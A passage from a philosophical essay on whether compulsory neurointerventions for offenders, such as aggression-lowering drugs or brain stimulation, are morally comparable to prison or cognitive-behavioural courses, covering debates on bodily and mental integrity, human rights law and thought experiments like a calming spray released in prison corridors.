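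Barn objects more broadly that Douglas takes prison for granted. The harms Douglas lists to show that an injection is no worse than prison could equally persuade a reader that prison is wrong. Barn cites a 1997 survey in which 90% of prisoners in England and Wales had at least one mental disorder, counting drug dependence and alcohol misuse. Barn argues that even in a humane prison, rehabilitation would come from the teaching and the help with finding work, which the state could provide without locking anyone up.

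Douglas is unsure whether minimal incarceration is permissible. Because his conclusion is conditional, it would still hold if such incarceration were wrong, but it would then give no support to compulsory injections. He claims only to have found no good argument for the robustness claim, not to have disproved it, and he does not claim that compulsory injections are justified. He thinks a right to mental integrity may provide a better objection to them than the right to bodily integrity does.

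### From prison to a course

The parity argument compares neurocorrectives with courses, and a treatment can be no worse than prison but much worse than a course. A £5,000 fine is easier to bear than a year in prison, but it is still excessive if £50 would do. A prisoner on a thinking-skills course spends about 60 hours in a classroom instead of elsewhere in the prison. The course doesn't confine him any further, and nothing enters his body. Courts can also send people on courses for offences too minor to deserve prison, and these people may never have become liable to the kind of confinement that Douglas uses as his comparison.

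Douglas's conclusion therefore supports the parity argument only with an added premise, such as the claim that an injection imposes no more on an offender than a compulsory course does. This claim is not absurd, since an injection takes a few minutes, while Kansas wanted Robert Lile to spend 18 months in treatment and write down his entire sexual history. But a course burdens an offender's time and privacy, so showing that it is as serious as a forced injection would mean weighing quite different rights against each other, which Douglas's comparison with prison does not do.

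The other possibility is that the injection imposes more but also prevents more crime. In *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, Pugh and Douglas (2016) address this possibility by analogy with infectious disease. They ask of any forced treatment how grave a harm it would prevent, how well it works, what else the money could buy, whether something less restrictive would do, and whether the burden is proportionate to the threat. Courses are less restrictive, but Pugh and Douglas argue that a more restrictive treatment can still be permissible if it is substantially more effective. They note that critics had found no good evidence that psychological programmes for sexual offenders prevent reoffending.

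The later English evaluation strengthened that doubt, but the failure of a course is not evidence that a drug works, and sertraline did no better than a placebo in the Australian trial. So there is currently no good evidence for this premise in the case of drugs meant to reduce violence.

Courses are also compulsory in a weaker sense than prison, since the law allows penalties for staying away but not physical force. Treating injections like courses would therefore allow the state, at most, to penalise a man for refusing one. Anyone who thinks staff may hold him down has to return to the comparison with prison.

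### Article 3 and medical necessity

Kirchmair's most important objection rests on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment, whatever the person has done. If a forced injection counts as such treatment or punishment, the offender's liability is irrelevant, and Douglas's opponents have the robust right they need.

Kirchmair relies on the European Court of Human Rights' decisions about medical treatment. In a Slovak case, doctors had sterilised a Roma woman without her informed consent, and the court found a breach of Article 3 even though the doctors had not meant to mistreat her. The court makes an exception for treatment that the authorities can convincingly show to be medically necessary, provided they follow proper procedures, but Kirchmair thinks it would not cover neurocorrectives. In an Austrian case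 about this exception, hospital staff had injected an extremely aggressive psychiatric patient with sedatives to deal with an immediate danger, whereas a neurocorrective is meant to change how someone behaves for years afterwards.

Kirchmair concludes that the court's decisions already rule out every neurocorrective given without consent. This goes further than the Slovak case supports. The court decides whether treatment is severe enough to breach Article 3 partly by how long it lasts and what it does to the person, and sterilisation is usually permanent. A drug that suppresses a man's sex drive for months might well be severe enough, but a mild drug that wears off overnight might not be. Kirchmair would allow safe neurocorrectives with the offender's consent, even as a condition of parole.

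### Treatment that benefits the offender

Dore‐Horgan argues that treatment without valid consent must benefit the offender, because this condition is a safeguard against abuse. The argument does not depend on a special right to beneficial treatment. Medicine already follows roughly the same rule when consent is missing. In the United Kingdom, for example, doctors who treat someone who cannot consent must act for that person's benefit.

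Weaker safeguards seem insufficient. The state could require that the harm of treatment be proportionate to the danger the offender poses, but officials tend to overestimate the danger from people the public fears. It could also require that the treatment be less harmful than any alternative that works. Dore‐Horgan imagines a drug that stops a man's violent impulses but leaves him apathetic. If the only alternative is more years in an overcrowded and violent prison, the drug may pass this test, but only because the prison is so bad.

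A rule against doing harm requires nearly the same thing as a rule requiring benefit. Treating a man against his will harms him, so the drug has to do him enough good to offset that harm. Nobody can make the harm and the good balance exactly, so in practice the rule means aiming for a net benefit.

The condition would rule out the drug that causes apathy, but not one that helped a man control his temper without dulling him. He would not need to have a recognised disorder, so the condition is broader than medical necessity. Treating a man for his own good when he has refused may seem paternalistic. Dore‐Horgan answers that the main purpose is still to protect other people, and that the requirement to benefit him only limits how the state may do so.

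It is hard to say who should decide what counts as a benefit. Dore‐Horgan admits that the condition needs a clear account of benefit and suggests starting from the standards used in medicine, health policy and education. But officials who overestimate how dangerous a man is may also overestimate how much he would benefit from losing his sex drive. A court could reduce this risk by giving the decision to doctors who do not work for the prison, and by treating the man's reasons for refusing as evidence of what is good for him. The same condition could reasonably apply to courses, since courts order people onto them without free consent. Officials would then have had to check whether the English course for sexual offenders was benefiting the men.

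### When nothing breaks the skin

The seriousness of the intrusion depends a good deal on the method. The table excludes effects on thought and feeling, and any force staff might use to make an offender cooperate.

| Method | What happens to the body | Bodily intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulation | A surgeon opens the skull, implants electrodes and puts a control unit under the skin | Severe |
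| Injected drug | A needle breaks the skin and the drug spreads through the body | Moderate |
| Tablet | The man swallows it himself and the drug spreads through the body | Slight to moderate |
| Transcranial direct current stimulation | Electrodes rest on the scalp and a weak current passes through the skull | Slight |
| Transcranial magnetic stimulation | A coil near the head sends magnetic pulses through the skull, sometimes without touching it | Slight or none |
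| Cognitive-behavioural programme | Nothing touches or enters the body | None |

Douglas uses electrical stimulation as a fallback in case Shaw is right about injections. He compares it to waking someone by switching on a light. The light passes through her eyelids and reaches the retina, which lies inside the skull, yet nobody would call this a serious violation of her body. If the current is no more invasive than the light, the right to bodily integrity gives little protection against it.

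A man who refuses stimulation has to be kept still for 15 or 20 minutes with electrodes on his head. That could take straps or several members of staff, which is a much more serious interference than the electric current. Bodily integrity is therefore still a good objection to forcing stimulation on someone who resists, but a very weak one when he sits down without being forced because he would otherwise lose his parole. Many men attend a cognitive-behavioural course for the same reason.

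The current also changes how readily nerve cells fire, which could count as an interference with the body. The change is tiny, but some philosophers think that its effect on how the person functions matters as well as its size. A small alteration to a heart valve is serious if it stops the blood from flowing, so a small alteration to the brain might be serious if it changes what a person feels and does.

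This makes the objection stronger, but it oddly implies that a current would hardly infringe the man's right unless it reduced his aggression. The objection might also apply to courses, since they change the brain in order to change what people do. To exclude them, one would have to say that a change in the brain counts only if it is produced physically, and then explain why that matters when the current does no damage and the man barely feels it. That explanation would have to appeal to what the current does to his mind, and how.

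## An aggression-lowering drug and the right to mental integrity

Giving a man a tablet he has refused might wrong him because of what it does to his mind, even if it has no physical side effects. The right to mental integrity would explain why, but Douglas noted in 2014 that hardly anyone had worked out which kinds of influence would infringe it. The answer matters for the comparison with cognitive-behavioural courses, which are meant to change how a man thinks and what he wants without interfering with his body.

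### What else the drug does

Birks and Buyx (2018), in *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions*, imagine that a court orders a man convicted of a violent offence to take a drug. The drug makes him less aggressive, and so less likely to attack anyone, but he also loses his desire for sex with consenting adults and becomes restless. The example is plausible because antidepressants that raise serotonin, such as sertraline, can have both side effects.

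Philosophers usually discuss a drug whose only effect is to make reoffending less likely. Birks and Buyx call the question of whether a state may impose such a drug the Constrained Question. Their Expansive Question is whether a state may impose a drug that also affects parts of the offender's life unrelated to his crime. They think courts need an answer to the Expansive Question, because every effective drug for the brain has side effects. Implanted electrodes also have side effects, since even the smallest ones affect tissue that has several functions.

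On Birks and Buyx's account, a person harms someone's interest in mental integrity by intentionally altering his desires, against his settled wishes, in a way that bypasses his thinking. Hypnosis and brainwashing do this, but giving him arguments or evidence does not, because he can think about them. This harm is separate from any misery the man might feel if the drug made him restless or took away his sexual desire. If the drug ended his desire for his wife and he never missed it, he would still have lost something that nobody had a right to take. If he wanted the change, the drug would not harm him in this way.

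Restlessness fits this account less well than the lost sexual desire does. Restlessness is not a desire, and it is bad mostly because of how it feels, so it looks more like ordinary suffering.

### Desires worth keeping

Birks and Buyx accept that removing some desires may not harm a person. On the view they consider, a desire is as good or bad as the thing desired. A desire to have sex with children is disvaluable because it would be wrong to act on it, while a desire for sex with a consenting adult is valuable. The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous life is valuable only if the person spends it on acceptable pursuits. If there is nothing valuable about freely forming a wish to hurt people, a drug that removes the wish takes away nothing valuable. A more cautious version of the view is only that interfering with valuable desires is worse than interfering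 with disvaluable ones.

On either version, the drug's side effects are a bigger problem than its purpose. The state might be entitled to weaken the man's urge to attack people, but it would need a much better reason to end his interest in sex.

The distinction is harder to apply to aggression than to a desire for children. Shaw points out that a drug of this kind could also weaken a passion for boxing, a decision to join the army or a willingness to fight in self-defence. The man who punched someone in the dinner queue may have a quick temper that also makes him step in when others bully his cellmate. Even the effect the court wants would therefore weaken some desires worth keeping, and it is hard to describe a drug that would lower aggression without doing so.

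Whether a desire is valuable can also depend on the circumstances. Birks and Buyx contrast wanting to steal to save a life with wanting to steal to pay for cigarettes. They leave open how to sort desires in general, and assume for the sake of argument that the law is just and that offences involve only disvaluable desires. A real court could not assume this and would have to decide which of a prisoner's desires deserved protection. Many people would hesitate to give a court that power.

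### Reasons to believe in the right

Bublitz and Merkel defend a broad right to mental self-determination, under which people may control their own minds and others must not severely interfere with that control or exploit existing mental weaknesses. This right would forbid a restaurant from spiking its customers' drinks with something that made them hungrier. They find it odd that cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. Libertarians who follow the philosopher John Locke hold that people own their bodies. Bublitz and Merkel argue that anyone who accepts this has good reason to accept that people also own their minds, because a person's mind is even more central to who they are.

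Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, think Bublitz and Merkel move too quickly from the claim that states must not tamper with minds to the claim that people have a right against it. Perhaps states should refrain simply because tampering usually does more harm than good. Douglas and Forsberg set out three better-developed arguments for a legal right but are not convinced that any succeeds.

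The first argument rests on intuitions about cases. A barista slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks sad. Another slips a mild asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who is wheezing. Both drugs enter the body in the same way and do some good, yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, or at least wrong in a further way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain this. It would also explain what is wrong with hypnotising people against their will, or showing them distressing images whenever they do something that an authority dislikes. Neither of these practices puts anything into the body, so a right based on such intuitions would restrict some psychological treatments as well as drugs.

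Their second argument is about consistency. People who defend the right to bodily integrity usually say that we own ourselves, that we are sovereign over ourselves as a state is over its territory, or that the right protects our autonomy. These reasons all seem to apply to the mind at least as well as to the body.

The third argument concerns technology and mainly answers objections to the right. A separate right would be unnecessary if nobody could interfere with the mind, or if the right to bodily integrity already covered every way of doing so. But magnetic stimulation can change how someone feels without touching them. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a housemate who uses it on you while you sleep, to relieve the pain in your leg after a half-marathon. Brain imaging may also help answer the objection that courts could not tell when someone's mind had changed, by making such changes easier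 to detect. English law already treats some psychiatric injuries as bodily harm if an expert confirms them.

Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, says it is not obvious that people have a moral right against mental interference, whatever the law should say. He also denies that people are always entitled to refuse influence on their minds. If you compliment a stranger on his clothes or tell him off for dropping litter, you change his mental state without asking him, but you do not wrong him. Any right must therefore be narrower than a right against all mental influence.

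To find the narrower right, Douglas imagines that your housemate Lucien has been gloomy and refuses to see a counsellor. While Lucien sleeps, you put electrodes on his head and pass a weak current through the parts of his brain that control mood. He feels much better for a week and has no side effects. Douglas thinks you have wronged Lucien. He considers several explanations, such as a right to refuse and a right against interference with autonomous thought, and argues that each leaves part of the wrong unexplained. He concludes that people probably have a right against mental interference as well as a right over their bodies.

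He does not try to define mental interference completely, but he thinks it is clear enough that altering someone's mind by purely physical means, with no mental process involved, counts. Making a woman believe it will rain by stimulating her brain is interference, while telling her the forecast is not. Deception, threats and rhetorical tricks fall in a large grey area between the two.

Lucien's case is persuasive partly because you act in secret on someone who threatens nobody. A court that orders medication acts openly and to protect other people. The case may show that the man who refuses the drug has a right at stake, but not how strong that right is.

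It also matters whether the right protects only autonomy. A man whose temper keeps wrecking his plans might be better able to run his life once a drug had calmed him. If the right protected only his autonomy, the drug might not infringe it. Douglas thinks some interference is wrong even when it does not reduce a person's autonomy, so on his version of the right, the drug could still infringe it.

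### Prison and intention

A supporter of the drug can reply that prison also changes people's minds, often for the worse. If prison left the man equally restless and uninterested in sex, it would seem just as objectionable in this respect. Birks and Buyx reject this conclusion, even for a decent prison without overcrowding or violence. They rely on the common view that intended harm is harder to justify than merely foreseen harm.

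Birks and Buyx use a well-known philosophical example to challenge the claim that nobody intends the drug's side effects. The claim seems plausible because the court wants the man to be less aggressive and would happily switch to a drug that did nothing else. In the example, explorers are trying to escape from a flooding cave. The largest gets stuck in the only exit, and the others can save themselves only by blowing him up with dynamite. They can't claim that they intended to blow him to pieces but merely foresaw his death, because for him being blown to pieces is dying.

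The philosopher William Fitzpatrick explains the example by distinguishing what constitutes a result from what causes it. If you know that one thing constitutes another, you cannot intend one without the other. If it only causes the other, you may merely foresee the result. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people, for example, may foresee that it will kill one person on the other track without intending that death. With invented scores for serotonin, Birks and Buyx apply the distinction as follows:

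1. Before treatment, the man's serotonin score is 20, and he is likely to be aggressive.
2. The drug raises the score to 50, which makes him less aggressive.
3. A score of 50 also makes him restless, and the people who order the drug know this.
4. Raising his score to 50 therefore constitutes making him restless, so anyone who intends the increase also intends the restlessness.
5. Prison may make him just as restless, but it only causes the restlessness, so a judge who sends him there may merely foresee it.

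Birks and Buyx conclude that the drug is objectionable in a way that prison need not be, because an ordinary judge who sends a man to prison does not intend to damage his mind, though a vindictive judge might.

Step 4 is hard to accept. Shaw argues that the cave example works because the explorers intend their companion to be blown to pieces, which constitutes his death, while lighting the fuse only causes it. A testosterone-lowering drug is intended to remove the man's desire for children. Losing that desire does not constitute losing his desire for his partner, which is separate, so the drug merely causes both losses. The same is true of aggression and restlessness.

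Birks and Buyx's view would also mean that all the known effects of a medicine are intended and none are side effects. A doctor who prescribed an antihistamine for an itch, knowing that it caused drowsiness, would intend to make the patient drowsy. Birks and Buyx accept this consequence, but few doctors would agree that they intend to make their patients feel sick. Birks and Buyx also say that it would make no difference if a sedative could relieve the restlessness, just as it would make no difference if future doctors could put the explorer back together. But a man whose serotonin is high can already take a sedative and feel calm, whereas nobody today survives being blown to pieces. This suggests that high serotonin causes restlessness rather than constituting it.

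Shaw adds that Birks and Buyx's reasoning could make prison's effects look intended too. In one study, prisoners did worse on tests of attention and impulse control after three months in prison. If knowing that a drug always has an effect is enough to make that effect intended, then judges will intend more of prison's damage as researchers come to understand it better.

Lim (2018), in *Is Incarceration Better than Neurointervention?*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering prisoners' relationships. In a passage Shaw quotes, Lim argues that people's self-worth and even their ability to reason depend on their place among others. Prison cuts prisoners off from valuable relationships and marks them as untrustworthy, so harm to their self-image is part of imprisonment.

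Shaw thinks we can resist this by saying that prison causes such harm only as a side effect. That seems right about attention and impulse control, but Lim's point is harder to dismiss. Separation from other people is much of what imprisonment is, so a judge who intends imprisonment cannot easily treat the separation as a side effect. It is less certain that the separation also damages prisoners' self-worth, because some keep theirs.

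Shaw also thinks intention matters less than the argument assumes. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that will shorten her life, when another would work equally well without doing so. The doctor may not intend to shorten her life, but that is a poor excuse. Similarly, a state that leaves prisoners with nothing to do, knowing that exercise and education would limit the damage to their minds, cannot defend itself just by saying that the damage was a side effect.

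Vallentyne (2018), in *Neurointerventions*, describes Birks and Buyx's conclusion as pro tanto, meaning that interference with mental integrity counts against a compulsory drug but other considerations may outweigh it. Even if their argument succeeded, a drug with mild side effects might still be better than ten years in prison.

Jared Craig objects to the comparison with prison more generally. Douglas lists Craig's 2016 reply to him among works proposing a right against interference with our autonomous agency. In *The Criminal Brain*, Craig (2024) examines "punishment equivalence arguments", which are arguments that safe and effective neurointerventions are ethically viable alternatives to prison. These arguments depend on the assumptions that the state has the authority to punish, that the treatments are safe and effective, that direct and indirect interventions affect the brain similarly,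 and that the treatments are morally equivalent to ordinary punishments. Craig concludes that the arguments offer little guidance in many foreseeable cases, because prisons are in crisis and we understand little about the brain, and that neurointerventions threaten mental freedom in distinctive ways. The disappointing trials of sertraline and methylphenidate make the practical part of his objection convincing, but only against today's drugs.

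None of this distinguishes the drug from a cognitive-behavioural course. Birks and Buyx use intention to distinguish drugs from prison, where a judge may merely foresee that a man's mind will change. But a course leader also intends to change how the members think and what they want. If the drug violates mental integrity and the course does not, the reason must be how each changes the mind.

### After a conviction

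Douglas accepts that people may forfeit part of their right against mental interference, as they can forfeit part of their right over their body. If I attack you in the street and you hold me down, you probably do not infringe my right over my body, because I have forfeited my protection against being held.

An attacker forfeits protection only against what it takes to stop him. A man who has been in prison for two years is not attacking anyone, so the forfeiture argument has to cover crimes he might commit later. Many people accept that it does when it is used to justify prison, so the challenge Douglas raised about injections also arises for mental integrity.

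Birks and Buyx's distinction suggests a possible limit. The man may have forfeited protection for his desire to hurt people, but he has done nothing to forfeit protection for his desire for his wife. On this view, the state could give him a drug against his will if it affected only the first desire, but not the drug in the example or, probably, any other existing drug. But we don't expect prison to be so precise. It stops a bank robber from robbing banks, but it also stops him from visiting his mother, which was never wrong. Anyone who says that only dangerous desires are open to interference must explain why the state may restrict harmless movements.

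The answer under human rights law is mixed. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2026), in *Minds, freedoms and rights*, note that the state may limit some rights in order to prevent crime. For instance, it can sometimes take a person's DNA by force, even though this infringes the rights to privacy and bodily integrity. The European Court of Human Rights protects mental integrity under the right to respect for private life. According to Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, this protection covers bullying at school and damage to reputation, but only if the effects are "sufficiently adverse". The court has not said how this applies to drugs, and Ligthart asks whether making someone less aggressive would count as adverse. The threshold for infringing bodily integrity is low, since even a cheek swab without consent is enough.

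Article 3 of the European Convention allows no such limits. Shaw proposes that its ban on degrading treatment should cover disrespect for a person's ability to reason, even when it causes no suffering. In a case about life sentences, one judge wrote that people who commit terrible crimes still "carry within themselves the capacity to change". Shaw argues that forcing a drug on an offender to reshape his motives denies that he has this capacity. The court has not yet applied the judge's idea to compulsory drugs.

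Gabriel De Marco and Thomas Douglas reply to Shaw that some repeat offenders may really lack this capacity, in which case the drug would not misrepresent them. Shaw answers that a court has already treated a man as rational if it convicts him and does not find him insane. This is not a strong answer, because a man can be sane enough to convict and still have failed to control his temper after five courses. Shaw also argues that a true message can be disrespectful, such as a public announcement that someone did badly on an intelligence test. This argument is more convincing, but a court that orders a man onto a thinking-skills course also announces that there is something wrong with how he thinks.

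### The same rights applied to a compulsory course

The philosopher Christopher Bennett has proposed a principle, which he calls opacity respect, that seems to rule out the course as well as the drug. He argues that if people are rational enough to be convicted, respecting them as equals means taking their reasoning at face value and not examining it for hidden flaws. Shaw objects that this would condemn ordinary talking therapy, in which a therapist often asks whether a man's stated reason is only an excuse. The group does much the same when it asks the man from the dinner queue how he knew the laughter was about him. Bennett replies that therapy is acceptable because it engages reason. But as Shaw says, if engaging reason is what makes therapy acceptable, opacity adds little to the argument.

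Both treatments would also violate a right to complete control over one's own mind, since the course is meant to change a man's attitudes whether or not he agreed to attend. Ligthart rejects this version of the right because nobody has such control. Most thoughts and desires arise without our choosing them, and we cannot change a belief just by wanting to. Taken literally, the right would also forbid complimenting a stranger on his clothes, because the compliment could affect his thoughts or feelings without his consent.

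Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a much narrower right in 2017. They define a threat to mental integrity as an action that directly manipulates signals in the brain, happens without informed consent and results in physical or psychological harm. The drug in the example would qualify if the man's restlessness or loss of desire harmed him, but a harmless drug that calmed him would not. A course would never qualify, however much harm it did, because it doesn't manipulate brain signals directly. This exclusion is hard to defend, because the English course for sexual offenders may have made some men more likely to reoffend, which would be much worse for them than a few weeks of restlessness. Ligthart asks why directness should decide whether the right applies at all.

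Ligthart prefers a version of the right that covers any significant mental interference. How direct and harmful the interference is then helps to decide whether the state can justify it. A compulsory course that greatly changed a man's attitudes would therefore probably need justifying, but it would be easier to justify than a drug that did the same.

The table applies each version to a man who has refused treatment and has not forfeited his protection, on the assumption that the course works through his own thinking.

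| Version of the right | The drug in the example | A drug that removes only violent desires and does no other harm | A compulsory course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete control over one's mind | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
| Bennett's opacity respect, taken strictly | Condemned | Condemned | Condemned |
| Ligthart: no significant interference | Hard to justify | Needs justifying | Needs justifying, but easier to justify |
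| Bublitz and Merkel: no severe loss of mental control | Condemned | Condemned | Allowed, unless it exploits a weakness |
| Douglas: no interference by purely physical means | Condemned | Condemned | Left open |
| Birks and Buyx: protection for valuable desires only | Condemned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ienca and Andorno: no direct and harmful interference | Condemned if it harms him | Allowed | Allowed |

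Every version of the right counts against the drug in the example, though Ienca and Andorno's does so only if the drug causes harm. But two versions allow both the targeted drug and the course. A supporter of the parity argument could adopt one of these and say that the only objection to the drug in the example is its side effects. They could also allow both treatments under any version by holding that an offender has forfeited the right's protection.

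Versions of the right to mental integrity that rule out both treatments are too broad, since they would also make it hard to justify criticising anyone who had not asked for it. Critics of the drug therefore need a version that rules out even the targeted drug but allows the cognitive-behavioural course. Bublitz and Merkel offer one, and Douglas's version might do the same if he could show that therapy falls outside the grey area. Both versions depend on a difference in how the treatments work, and a course that relies on drills and rewards may work too much like the drug to be allowed.

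### Punishing a changed man

If either treatment worked very well, it would also raise the question of whether the man should still serve the rest of his sentence. Tesink imagines an offender who receives ten years for several violent crimes and accepts a neurointervention as part of his rehabilitation. Tesink argues that if the intervention changes him a great deal, making him serve the rest of the ten years may be unjust.

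The argument uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit thought that psychological connectedness is what matters about remaining the same person over time. This connectedness consists of the memories, beliefs, intentions and other mental states that link someone to their earlier self, and these links can be many or few. If blame depends on connectedness, a man who has lost many of his links to the person who committed the crime is less to blame than he was. Most theories of punishment say that nobody should suffer more than he deserves, so a sentence that was fair when the judge passed it may become too long.

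A fairly small change could make a large difference, because a treatment for violence would target the traits that make the man blameworthy, including his aggression, his self-control and his ability to recognise the harm he does.

Tesink accepts that the argument also applies to cognitive or behavioural therapy. If therapy changed the traits behind a man's crime, the rest of his punishment would be harder to justify too. But Tesink thinks neurointerventions raise the problem more sharply because they may change someone suddenly, whereas therapy usually works over months or years and so leaves more overlapping links in place.

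Speed seems less important than this suggests. A man who changes slowly has a longer chain of links to his past, but blame should depend on how much he now shares with the man who committed the crime. Two men who end up equally calm and considerate may share equally little with their violent selves, even if one took a week to change and the other took two years. The contrast in speed also doesn't always hold. Studies that Tesink cites describe sudden gains during cognitive-behavioural therapy, and some neurointerventions work gradually.

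Some people would say that a man who reforms by thinking about what he did deserves a shorter sentence, but one who simply takes a drug does not. Tesink replies that a drug's effects can become a man's own, especially if he wanted them after years of unsuccessful therapy. In any case, if a man deserves less blame because his links to his past have weakened, it should not matter what weakened them.

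A more basic objection is that a man's guilt is fixed when he commits the crime. Tesink answers that the state would then be punishing someone only weakly connected to the guilty man. This answer works only for people who accept that a change of character can make someone partly a different person, and many will not. A man who has become calmer still remembers the assault and may feel ashamed of it, and the shame makes sense only if he thinks he did it. He might deserve mercy for having changed, but that does not make him less guilty.

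The evidence does not suggest that such changes are common. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have become apathetic or impulsive after deep brain stimulation, but Tesink notes that these effects are not typical. In the Australian trial, sertraline did not reduce the men's impulsivity more than a placebo did, so their taking it is no reason to shorten their sentences on these grounds.

If a treatment did change people this much, parole boards would struggle to respond, because they assess whether a man is still dangerous, not how much punishment he still deserves. Tesink also worries that they might dismiss a sudden change as artificial. Giving the treatment only at the end of the sentence would avoid the problem, but a man who wanted help with his temper might then have to wait ten years for it. Shortening sentences for those who change would put more pressure on every prisoner to accept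 the treatment.

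## Calming spray, green walls and a literature class: does bypassing reasoning matter?

Critics who reject the drug but accept the course must explain why it matters how a treatment changes someone's mind. Most answer that a drug bypasses reasoning, while a course engages it. In his 2018 chapter *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas tests this answer on imaginary prisons, without the side effects and secrecy that make real examples hard to judge.

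### Two sprays, a coat of paint and a reading class

In Calming Spray, prisoners have been attacking one another, and the superintendent announces that staff will release a visible but odourless spray into the corridors. The spray acts on one region of the brain to weaken extreme aggressive impulses. It has no other significant mental effects and no known health risks, and using it is legal. Violence falls after its release. Douglas expects most readers to find releasing the spray at least somewhat wrong, even if preventing the attacks might justify it.

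In Antiviral Spray, the problem is an outbreak of a respiratory virus. The spray enters the bloodstream of everyone who breathes it and makes them less infectious, though it does nothing for their own illness. It lasts as long as the calming spray, prevents about as much harm and intrudes on the body just as much, yet Douglas suspects that most people will mind it less. If they do, part of what is wrong with the calming spray must be its effect on the mind.

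In Calming Walls, the superintendent has the corridors painted a soothing green, and the sight of it weakens the same aggressive impulses. Douglas assumes that the colour works through an automatic process below awareness, rather than by giving the prisoners a reason to be calm. He finds the paint morally innocuous and addresses his argument only to people who agree.

Douglas briefly considers a literature class that the superintendent could have tried instead of the spray. Prisoners read books chosen to make them feel for the victims of violence, and they have fewer violent outbursts. They change by thinking about what they read, which Douglas says plausibly makes the class less problematic than the spray.

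| Case | Something enters the body | Aggression falls | Works through the senses | Works through reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calming Spray | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Antiviral Spray | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calming Walls | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Literature class | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What separates the spray from the walls

If the spray is worse than the paint because of what it does to the mind, some difference between them should explain why, but Douglas looks for one and finds none.

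Douglas credits Reinhard Merkel with the suggestion that a superintendent is entitled to choose the colour of the walls but not the chemistry of the prisoners' brains. Douglas asks why she may not influence their brain chemistry. If the reason is that their bodies belong to them, this is the bodily objection again, which does not concern the mind. If the reason is the effect on their minds, it needs more explanation, because she may change prisoners' minds in many ways. She may tell a man that he is going home tomorrow, if it is true, and she may make prisoners less aggressive by educating them. So the objection must be to how the spray changes their minds. But the best explanations of why that is wrong would apply equally to a doctor or an employer, so her position as superintendent is irrelevant.

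Neither the spray nor the paint gives anyone a reason to be calm, so readers who find the paint innocuous can't object to the spray on that ground.

One clear difference is that the paint works only on people who see it, whereas the spray would also calm a blind prisoner. Douglas considers two reasons why this might matter morally.

Working through the senses does not make the green paint much more transparent than the spray. The prisoners can see the spray, and the superintendent has announced it. They cannot observe how it calms them, but they can observe hardly more of how the paint does, because everything after they notice the green walls happens below awareness.

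It might also be easier to resist. A prisoner could try to resist the paint at three points:

1. He could avoid looking at the walls, but only by extreme measures such as keeping his eyes shut for hours. He could avoid the spray by wearing a gas mask.
2. He could look at the walls and refuse to believe that they are green, except that people have no such control over what they see.
3. He could believe that they are green and refuse to be calmed. The process is automatic, so he would have to work against it indirectly, perhaps by stirring up his own rage. He could do the same against the spray.

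Douglas stipulates that resisting costs the same in both cases, and says that the spray still seems worse.

That leaves three options, each with a problem. The first is to say that the calming spray's mental effect is no worse than the paint's, so the only serious objection to the spray is that it enters the body. But then it should seem about as bad as the antiviral spray, and it seems worse. The second is to say that using the paint is seriously wrong too, which would cast doubt on many ordinary ways of arranging people's surroundings. The third is to insist that the calming spray's mental effect is worse without being able to say why. Douglas does not choose between them.

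The intuition behind all this may be less reliable than it looks. When people hear that a prison is spraying a drug into its corridors, they probably think of tear gas, secret experiments and officials who turned out to be wrong about the risks. Those associations may persist even when people are told that this spray is harmless and no harder to avoid than paint. If so, the intuition that remains after Douglas's stipulations is partly a reaction to the sprays that real prisons would use.

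### Whether small differences add up

Ivanković (2023), in *What (if anything) morally separates environmental from neurochemical behavioral interventions?*, replies that Douglas may be wrong to look for a single decisive difference. He compares four pairs of influences. Within each pair, the two are equally strong and have no side effects. One cafeteria puts fruit and vegetables at eye level, while another sprays the air with something that makes people want them. One diner paints its walls red to make customers hungry, while another adds an appetite-raising hormone to the drinks. One doctor wears a white coat to gain patients' trust, while another sprays the room with oxytocin. One city plants parks to reduce violence and suicide, while another puts lithium in the water. The chemical method seems worse in every pair, and Ivanković offers three partial explanations.

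Ivanković gives limited weight to the fact that the chemical has to enter the body, because he agrees with Douglas that the mental effect matters more. He also mentions a doctor who uses the scent of vanilla to make patients more trusting. Patients inhale the scent as they would inhale oxytocin, but it is not clear that inhaling it makes the influence any worse.

Knowing about the influence may also help people avoid it. A student who knows that vegetables are placed at eye level to influence her can allow for this before it affects what she wants. If she knows about the spray, she still has to hold her breath or resist the craving once it starts. Ivanković imagines a university that promises to promote healthy eating and leaves booklets explaining its methods where students can find them. Students who object could read the booklet and avoid the food display's influence, but not the spray's.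 Citizens can also notice a suspicious food display themselves and complain about it, but they normally need equipment to detect a chemical.

The last explanation concerns whether a choice has to be made anyway. A cafeteria must put its food somewhere, but it doesn't have to change the chemistry of the air. Douglas had argued in another article that a spray only replaces one set of chemical influences with another, since the brain and the air always contain chemicals of some kind. Ivanković answers that arranging food is part of running a cafeteria, unlike dosing the air, though he allows an exception for ventilation. Whoever chooses a ventilation system affects how much oxygen people get and how well they concentrate, yet nobody objects. This suggests that people object to the spray less because it is chemical than because the cafeteria didn't need to use it.

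Ivanković thinks these differences together show that the chemical methods are worse, although none would be enough alone. He admits that the case is weaker for the red diner. Customers cannot easily avoid the walls even if they know what the colour is for, and although walls have to be some colour, they do not have to be one that makes people hungry.

The green prison has the same weaknesses, and its prisoners cannot eat elsewhere. They don't need equipment to detect Douglas's spray either, because it is visible and announced. The remaining differences are that the spray enters the body and that a prison has to paint its walls anyway. These are sensible reasons to try paint first if both would work, but they don't seem enough to make the spray wrong and the paint innocuous.

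### Why it might be wrong to bypass reasoning

If the paint is innocuous, bypassing reasoning can't always be wrong. It might still be wrong in some circumstances, and three critics of biological treatment suggest which ones.

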